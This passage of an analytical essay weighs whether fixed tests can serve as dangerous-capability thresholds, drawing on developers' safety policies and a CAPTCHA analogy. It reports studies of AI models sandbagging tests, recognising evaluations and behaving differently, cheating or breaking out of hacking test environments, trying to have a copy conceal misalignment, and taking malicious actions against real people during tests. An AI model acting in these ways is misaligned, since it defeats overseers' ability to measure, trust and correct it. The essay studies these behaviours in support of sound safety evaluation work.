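| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior management, on the group's advice | An internal governance body |

OpenAI comes closest to deciding on a test score alone, but only when the score is low. If a model doesn't reach the indicative threshold on any automated test, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it lacks the capability without investigating further. If the model does reach one, the group may accept that it has crossed the capability threshold or order a deep dive. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so low scores warrant caution.

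Google's policy includes the rule-out inference. Under the policy, a model that reaches none of the critical levels counts as an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities required" for the scenarios that concern Google. To support this inference, the company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets its alert thresholds so that a model should trigger them before it reaches a critical level.

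When a model sets off an alert, Google's staff assess how close it is to the dangerous capability. If they think it is still far away, they may change the alert threshold. This is sensible if the test was easier than its designers expected. But a company eager to release a model would also find the change convenient, and outsiders could tell which motive was behind it only if they saw the reasoning.

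Anthropic relies most on argument. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy tied each level of ability to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced this with a list of thresholds and a general requirement to make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The company therefore breaks no commitment when a test saturates, but nobody outside it can know beforehand which score would count against the model.

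The companies can partly do without proxy tests for AI research because they can measure their own progress. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if AI doubled the pace of progress, or if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or about 81-fold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

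A measure of the pace of progress has no maximum score, so it cannot saturate. Google also doesn't have to guess how hard others will try to elicit the ability, because it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. However, a developer that waits for the pace to double will recognise the threshold only after crossing it. Anthropic tries to avoid this by also counting a doubling it expects.

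The same test score could lead to stricter safeguards in one year than in another, depending on what other companies do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that this adds no meaningful risk, that OpenAI announces the change and that it stays more protective than the other company. Google also considers what other public models can already do. Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow those recommendations by itself.

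Company employees interpret the results in all three cases. Anthropic has promised an outside review of a regular risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge it. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review at any time.

### When low scores ran out

In April 2025 OpenAI could still write that its models' own limitations had made them safe to release in the areas it tracked. That position relied mainly on low scores, on tests that models could not yet pass, and less on safeguards against the gravest harms.

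Humanity's Last Exam is an example of how quickly a hard test can stop being hard. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI assembled its expert-level questions from many disciplines. In Phan and colleagues' paper introducing it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The top score rose 66 points in 22 months, although some of the gain comes from the tools.

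The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The best model scored below 10% on the original exam when it came out, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond within months of its release, in October 2026 testing by the firm Artificial Analysis. Humanity's Last Exam does not measure dangerous capabilities, and no developer's safeguards depend on it, but a proxy test made of difficult written questions would probably become too easy at a similar rate.

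The tests behind the thresholds have also become less useful as models have improved. Anthropic, for example, tracked its models' cyber ability with Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which the solver has to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden string. Given ten attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% seven months later. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them, given 30 attempts at each. The extra attempts helped, so this result can't be fairly compared with the earlier two. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that its cyber tests were saturated and that it could no longer use them to track progress.

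Anthropic had the same trouble testing AI research ability, for which its policy at the time set a formal threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would reach this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for it, so in the system card Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better software around the model could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

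The survey is harder to saturate than a coding test because its respondents have watched the model fail at real work. But it polled only 16 Anthropic employees about their own company's product. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, the result would be compatible with about one employee in six holding the opposite opinion.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the difficulty that month in its log of policy updates. It had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company therefore met part of the threshold's requirements anyway, by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

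This is a reasonable response to a test whose results are no longer clear, since wrongly assuming that a model is harmless would be far worse than writing an unnecessary report. But two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy, and the current version has no threshold for automating entry-level research. Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. The sabotage reports continue in another form, because the current policy has a separate threshold for models that could do serious damage inside an organisation that relies on them. But Anthropic no longer formally rules on whether its models can do a junior researcher's job.

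### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's cyber assessments show what happens when a developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold. The company had judged earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to be at the High level in cybersecurity. The Critical level is much more demanding. A model must be able either to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write programs that exploit them without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

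OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI based this judgement on expert opinion and a few days of internal tests. It did not yet claim that Astra had reached the threshold, but it strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that Astra had not. This is the right burden of proof, because unnecessary safeguards would lose OpenAI some time and money, whereas waiting for certainty might have left a Critical model poorly guarded.

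Under the framework, OpenAI should stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI stopped only some of the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. Many tasks involving Astra remained suspended until OpenAI could move them to more secure computers, while others continued under the new rules. OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

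The test results were only one reason OpenAI slowed down. There had also been a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and OpenAI restricted its research computers immediately afterwards. Astra played no part in that incident. It is therefore impossible to say how much the test results alone would have slowed the company.

On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later, the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections. The release came only 27 days after the first warning. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to revise its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, but it was still planning the revision on 18 August 2026.

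Supporters of capability thresholds can fairly cite this episode. The tests detected the ability before release, and OpenAI made real sacrifices because of it. But the warning came after the model existed, and the company had to design some of the safeguards when it already had a model that needed them. This is worrying for anyone who hopes a threshold will give months of notice.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in the company's framework, so a further increase in hacking ability would not trigger anything new.

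### How large was the jump in Mythos?

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026. Its policy covers biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but sets no threshold for hacking. The company nevertheless restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack.

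Sceptics could suspect marketing, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

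An attacker usually has to both find a flaw and exploit it. Someone who can turn any known flaw into a working attack is most dangerous to people who are slow to install updates, while someone who finds new flaws threatens everybody. Anthropic therefore had good evidence for its restriction, but that evidence supported a narrower claim than a general leap in hacking. If the model had needed to meet OpenAI's Critical definition, which covers both finding and exploiting, the outcome would have depended on the half that Epoch AI found unclear.

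A developer that had scheduled its safeguards by extending the earlier trend would have had them ready seven months late. Cybench could no longer have shown the jump, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all of its tasks two months earlier.

Anthropic has since moved to harder tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the model substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on four named tests, including ExploitGym and one based on the Firefox web browser. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the newer model equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on all of its cyber tests. Evidently, these tests could still distinguish between models in September. But they have no threshold attached, so Anthropic decides case by case what a higher score should lead to.

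### The higher biology threshold

In biology, Anthropic's models have passed the lower threshold, which the company calls CB-1. The system card for Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The remaining dispute is about CB-2, which concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can replace the specialist a capable team would otherwise need to design and spread a new agent. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. At present, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists in the world. Anthropic revised this definition in May 2026 to match the feared scenario more closely.

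Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short, "with some uncertainty". It reasoned from that result when it assessed Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

Anthropic accepts that the models do well on much of the material, and bases its conclusion on particular things they get wrong. If building a novel weapon requires getting those things right, this is stronger evidence than a low average score, because doing well elsewhere cannot make up for a missing step. But the model would be working with people. A team of recent PhDs might catch its mistakes, in which case the model's weaknesses would not show that the team would fail.

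Building each judgement on the last one saves work, and it works while models improve in small steps. But an early mistake could carry over to later judgements. If Anthropic had misjudged the importance of a weakness in Mythos 5.1, it would have repeated the error for Opus 5.5.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major system card at length, agreed with Anthropic about the current model. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. These views are consistent, because a developer could be right about every model it has tested so far and still get no warning before a future model that brings a step change.

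In Anthropic's defence, its policy does not rely on a forecast, because the company must publish an analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. If the tests detect a step change after training but before release, there is still time to add safeguards. With OpenAI's Astra, the tests detected the change before the public got the model, as Anthropic would hope, but had not predicted it, as Mowshowitz would expect. A dangerous model could still be stolen or misused inside the company while only employees have access to it.

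The CB-2 decision may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. Reaching the threshold would commit Anthropic to applying its existing protections to a wider range of biological uses. It has probably taken much of that step already, because it released Opus 5.5 with what it calls expanded biological safeguards, the same ones it applied to two earlier models. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include much stronger security against model theft, but it has not promised to follow them unilaterally.

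OpenAI is in a similar position. It treats its latest models as High in biology but not Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for each level in its table of contents. Once a company treats its models as High, the tests for High can only confirm what it already assumes, so the tests for Critical are the ones that matter.

Some of the newer tests look more like research than an exam. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have memorised the answers, as models had done on SWE-bench Verified. But 21 results are too few to give a precise score. If OpenAI marked each estimate right or wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 70% could score from about 50% to 90%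 by chance.

In a second test, EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for problems in computational biology and is graded on accuracy and novelty. In a third, the research group Sequitur had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. All three tests are exploratory. They are less likely to saturate soon than a set of questions, but they cannot yet show whether a model has reached the Critical threshold, because nobody has established what score on any of them would indicate that.

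OpenAI also had SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, test the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological ability. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. It also tested versions without safeguards, so refusals did not hide what the model could do.

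The finding with the clearest effect was about the model's safeguards rather than its ability. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests from SecureBio's test on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. A result like that leads to an obvious repair within days, but when a biology score moves a few points in either direction, the company has to decide what the change means.

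### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic also has to judge whether its own models might sabotage its work because they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developer did not intend. A test for misalignment has a special weakness, because a misaligned model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from less severe kinds. From these claims it concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. It had previously rated this risk as very low, but became less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

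METR published a review of this argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

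The two organisations agree on the conclusion but not on what supports it, and this matters for the next model. As an illustration, if there were a 10% chance that a model would attempt serious sabotage, a 1% chance that it could do so unnoticed by ordinary means, and a 50% chance that the special safeguards would then miss it, the combined risk would be 0.05%. If a more capable successor had a 50% chance of going unnoticed and nothing else changed, the risk would rise to 2.5%, fifty times as high. An increase in ability would raise the risk much less for a company whose low risk came mainly from good alignment or reliable monitoring.

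Anthropic can answer that it never meant to rely on limited ability forever. Its policy allows a simple argument from limited ability while the danger is barely plausible, and calls for evidence from monitoring, internal restrictions and the model's own tendencies as the danger grows. The risk report also lists two limitations of its argument: abilities may change suddenly, and models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. In either situation, the company would have to depend on the parts of its case that METR found weakest.

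## Where the comparison with CAPTCHAs holds and where it fails

A CAPTCHA and a test of dangerous capability often work the same way. Both have a set of items and a pass mark, and somebody draws a conclusion about whatever took the test. The case against using such a test as a capability threshold has four premises:

1. The test stays fixed while the ability of the models that take it rises.
2. Its designers set its difficulty against the programs of their day, not against the dangerous act.
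3. A model can pass without the dangerous ability, and can fail despite having it.
4. Designers eventually run out of harder versions.

Therefore, a score on a fixed puzzle cannot serve for long, alone, as a capability threshold.

The word "alone" matters because, if passes and failures can mislead, the developer needs other evidence to interpret a score. The words "for long" matter because the test will stop being useful if ability keeps rising and harder versions run out. Someone could accept all four premises and still use a fixed test for a year alongside other evidence.

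For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's framework lets its advisory group seek no further evidence when a model scores low on the automated tests, and the argument applies directly to that rule. Developers might reply that they never rely on one kind of evidence. For alignment, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) does describe several kinds, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

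### How well the record supports the premises

The CAPTCHA record supports the premise about rising ability most strongly. Programs eventually passed nearly every CAPTCHA that researchers seriously attacked, including Asirra, whose designers had consulted vision experts first. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), a paper on CAPTCHAs made from typed characters and overlapping sounds, argues that if people can label examples of a task at scale, somebody will inevitably train a model to do it, and that models eventually solve any type of puzzle that doesn't change. Similarly, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI testing, calls any static benchmark a fixed target that optimisation will learn to get around. The record doesn't fully support the word "inevitably", and it is a poor guide to timing, since some puzzles lasted months and others more than four years.

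CAPTCHA designers, almost by definition, set the difficulty against current programs. AI developers sometimes do the same with their tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built one set of safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, after earlier tests had become relatively saturated. These tests measure whether a model responds safely, not what it can do, but a capability test built this way would have a pass mark that reflected the previous model's mistakes. Cybench instead took its tasks from hacking competitions for people. Human skill is a better reference point than an old model's errors, though solving a competition task is still different from carrying out the dangerous act itself. On this point, the comparison with CAPTCHAs therefore holds for some threshold tests and not others.

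The record shows that passes and failures can both mislead. A program that could not read passed a text CAPTCHA by counting pixels, and a CAPTCHA held up Claude Mythos 5 in the same session in which it broke into a company's database. A few cases don't show how often this happens, but for passes there is now some evidence from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI looked for forbidden shortcuts in 475 runs of its hacking tests for each of five models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs (about 67), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8% (about 37). Some searched the web for answers, and others got around the limits of the test environment.

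Even if all those runs had counted as successes, cheating would have added at most 14 percentage points to a model's score. The real effect was probably smaller, because some attempts must have failed and some of the models could have solved the task honestly. Some of the cheating also took skill. A model that breaks out of its test environment has shown hacking ability, although not the ability the test was meant to measure.

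*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testing can never establish an upper limit on a model's ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything it can do. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, but failure after thorough attempts to elicit the ability is still some evidence that it does.

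The premise that harder versions run out has the least support. CAPTCHA designers have few harder puzzles left mainly because the public has to be able to solve them, and threshold tests do not have this limit. Roundtable also found that the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went about tasks in a less humanlike way than two smaller models did, so a website can look for signs of a human instead of testing ability. AI developers do not have this alternative, because a capability test has to measure ability.

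Anthropic found harder hacking tests to replace Cybench, but it did not find a score on them that would mean a model was dangerous. A more defensible premise is that developers cannot produce harder tests and work out what the scores mean as fast as models improve. This is enough for the conclusion, because much of the time a developer would have only tests that were too easy or impossible to interpret.

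### Barriers and alarms

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a CAPTCHA is meant to keep programs out, while a threshold test is meant to warn developers when a model reaches a dangerous capability. A website loses its protection when a program passes its CAPTCHA. But when OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, they worked as intended, and the company strengthened its safeguards before release. On this view, the long list of broken CAPTCHAs is not an argument against threshold tests.

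The objection holds the first time models cross a threshold. A test that models soon outgrow can still give one useful warning, which might be enough if a danger had only one level. But models keep improving after that warning, and the test can't measure the further gains. In *Claude Mythos*, a review of the system card for Mythos Preview, Mowshowitz skipped the hacking section because its results "can be approximated with 'yes.'"

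Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, provide a mathematical model of this problem. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and suppose that a model has really reached level y. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test catches the model, so it is a lower bound. The tests have a sensitivity r(u) at each level u, which is higher where the testers have more or better tests. The probability that the tests reveal that the model has crossed a threshold y* is then:

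1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

When the model crosses the threshold, y equals y*, so the integral and the chance of detection are both zero. If the sensitivity is 2 per unit of the scale, the chance rises to 63% half a unit past the threshold and 86% a full unit past it. Even good tests therefore tend to detect the crossing late. If there are no tests above the threshold, r(u) is zero there, and the crossing goes undetected however capable the model becomes.

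The same equations show what happens when models surpass the hardest test. Suppose the tests have a sensitivity of 2 up to level 10 and there are no harder tests. Models at level 10 and level 15 both get an average estimate of about 9.5. The error grows from half a unit to five and a half, and the results can't be used to detect it.

Bova and colleagues assume that an AI model always fails tests above its real level. This rules out passing a test by a shortcut, so under their assumption the alarm can be late but never early. Real alarms can be early. If a model passes a proxy test while it is plainly harmless, the developer has good reason to raise the pass mark, as Google's policy allows. Each such change may be correct, but a company that has repeatedly raised the mark for good reasons will find it easier to raise it again for a bad one.

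A dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has moved its threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Either side can defend its position because the central estimate is just below 2 and the range extends well above it. This threshold is based on the pace of research rather than a fixed puzzle, so replacing puzzles with better measures would not remove the temptation to interpret a borderline result conveniently.

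### When a low score is useful

Anyone who attacks a CAPTCHA wants the solver to pass and will give it whatever help is worthwhile. With a capability test, the incentives can be reversed. A developer whose model scores low can release it sooner and with fewer safeguards. The developer could keep the score low without falsifying anything, by no longer trying to elicit better performance. The model might also gain by hiding an ability, if it had goals that a high score would obstruct. Nobody has had much reason to fail a CAPTCHA on purpose, so the history of CAPTCHAs provides almost no evidence about tests that a developer or model could benefit from failing.

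Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI models, describes two experiments on it. In one, researchers told a model to answer incorrectly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, although it readily gave the right answers without that instruction. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. It scored lower than it did without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

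The experiment with the instruction shows only that a model can follow an order to fail. The one with the warning is more worrying because nobody told the model to fail, though the researchers still supplied both the goal and the reason. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from 2025, similarly reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having abilities removed, and that the goals the testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was.

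Apollo found no sandbagging by GPT-5.5 on any of these tasks, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. On one task, GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% despite having an incentive to score below 50%. In 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the samples without the incentive. It may therefore have scored well because it was honest or because it recognised the test.

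Sandbagging is also hard to detect from scores. A model that deliberately avoids the right answers will score worse than random guessing, which gives it away. However, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B, used a simpler method when told to underperform. It favoured certain positions in the list, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. If the right answers are in random positions, this method scores about the same as guessing. The preference for two letters could still expose the model, but only if testers look for it.

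Testers can also read the model's reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever saying so in its reasoning, and expresses doubt that this will stay true. OpenAI has since found that Astra, when prompted to sandbag, can do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. The finding doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag unprompted, and nobody has shown a model doing so on a real threshold test.

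The difference in incentives makes CAPTCHAs a weaker guide to threshold tests, but it does not make the tests more reliable. CAPTCHA solvers had every reason to show what they could do, and their failures were still misleading, so a failure by a model that might benefit from failing is even weaker evidence of what it cannot do.

### When a model recognises the test

To underperform deliberately only on tests, a model has to recognise them. The OpenAI system card reports that Apollo found signs of such recognition in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Because these signs were so frequent and the testing period was short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

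In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR had a specific reason for this concern. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Without such a reason, METR's position would be unfair to developers, since no result could reassure it.

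Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers used tools that read a model's internal states, and in 43% of transcripts they linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic does not say how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

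*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in an environment that tempted models to cheat. When a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

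In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models reacted to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its performance, and giving it a false purpose worsened its performance.

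These findings may be compatible. peralice added a line announcing both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. If so, a model's score depends partly on its guess about what the testers want, and a wrong guess can make it look less safe than it is. Both experiments concern conduct. On a test of ability, recognition is dangerous mainly when the model also has a reason to fail, because a model that recognises the test and still does its best causes no problem.

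### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A website can replace a broken CAPTCHA within days or weeks if it has another one ready, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. If the developer learns a year later that the model is dangerous, a better test will not undo the release.

This objection applies only partly to most of the models that have come close to a threshold, because they run on their developers' own computers. The developer can withdraw such a model or change its safeguards, as OpenAI did after SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but it cannot recover stolen weights or undo harm already done with the model.

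Where the difference applies, it strengthens the case against relying on a fixed test. Publishing weights is more like sending an encrypted message than setting a CAPTCHA, because later methods of attack matter too. The published weights stay the same, but people keep finding better ways to prompt the model, train it further and equip it with tools. A low score on the day of release would be enough only if the model would also score low with those later methods. Further training turned Qwen3.5-9B from a poor CAPTCHA solver into a good one, and anyone who downloads a model can attempt the same with a more dangerous skill.

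### Testing the dangerous act itself

The comparison with CAPTCHAs is weakest when testers can test for a dangerous ability directly instead of using a proxy. A model that finds an unknown flaw in well-protected software and exploits it unaided has the ability, whatever it scores on other tests. Such a test is as hard as the dangerous act itself, so a model cannot easily pass it by a shortcut. A model that has the ability may still fail, however, if testers elicit it poorly.

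Tests this realistic carry their own risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI gave AI agents internet access during hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went well beyond their task and used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

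A simulation is safer but easier to recognise. AISI tested Astra on hard hacking problems in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the network. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this had affected its actions.

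Nobody can responsibly test a model by having people make a biological weapon, but exercises can come closer to that than written questions do. In one exercise from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, people worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise ends with a written plan, and graders judge whether it would work in a laboratory, so Anthropic's decision about novel weapons still depends on a proxy.

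## Setting thresholds that allow for rising capability

Developers will have to keep using proxy tests, and models will keep outgrowing them. A threshold can allow for this if its designers know the level of ability at which the test is informative and roughly how fast models are moving past that level.

### Why a fixed test loses information

Exam boards use a branch of statistics called item response theory to compare pupils who sat different papers. It places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a common version, the probability P that a test-taker gets an item right is:

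P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The number a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply P rises as ability passes difficulty.

The information that one item provides about θ is a²P(1 − P). This is highest when the test-taker is equally likely to pass or fail, and close to zero when either result is nearly certain. Information adds up over independent items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table shows the case where a = 1 and b = 0 for every item.

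| Ability θ | Chance of a right answer | Information per item | Standard error with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.23 |

A test-taker at θ = 3 would need to answer more than five times as many items as one at θ = 0 for an equally precise estimate. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that precision is also lost when a test is much too hard, because the test cannot separate weak models from very weak ones.

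Sharper items quickly become less informative as models improve. With a = 2, an item provides 1.0 unit of information at θ = 0 but only 0.01 at θ = 3, less than the blunter item. Epoch AI finds the same pattern in real benchmarks, where a steep curve suggests models will soon saturate the test. A threshold test therefore needs many items near the level where the developer has to act, and some well above it.

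### Acting before the threshold

A margin is the distance between the dangerous level and a lower level at which the developer has to act. It has to cover measurement error, any gains that better elicitation might bring after the test, and the progress models make while the developer prepares safeguards. Google's alert thresholds create such a margin. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a margin in time, since it also covers a doubling of progress that the company expects but has not yet observed.

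That clause was tested in November 2026. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed it. The study estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. If a company expects to meet a threshold imminently, the word "expect" in the clause no longer seems to exclude anything.

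A numerical margin would have left less to argue about. Anthropic could have promised to act at an estimated speed-up of 1.5, or as soon as the top of the estimated range reached 2. The second rule would encourage good measurement, because a company with poor measurements would have to act sooner. But outsiders would still need to see the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

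A margin will sometimes cause false alarms, in which a developer restricts a harmless model. The wider the margin, the more often this will happen, and the more tempted the developer will be to narrow it.

### Expiry dates

Standards bodies retire cryptographic keys before anyone has broken them. NIST's draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) proposes retiring a family of 224-bit hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, on 31 December 2030. The minimum security strength would rise from 112 to 128 bits on the same day (Archer, 2024, *NIST Releases Draft of SP 800-131A Rev3 for Upcoming Algorithm Transitions*). At 112 bits, the best known attack takes about 2¹¹² steps, and at 128 bits it would take 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as many.

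A 2,048-bit RSA key has a strength of 112 bits. According to AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths*, organisations that follow the rules may use such keys after 2030 only to decrypt old material or check its signatures. The approval lapses without anyone having to show that the keys have become unsafe, and anyone who wants to keep using them has to make a case for it.

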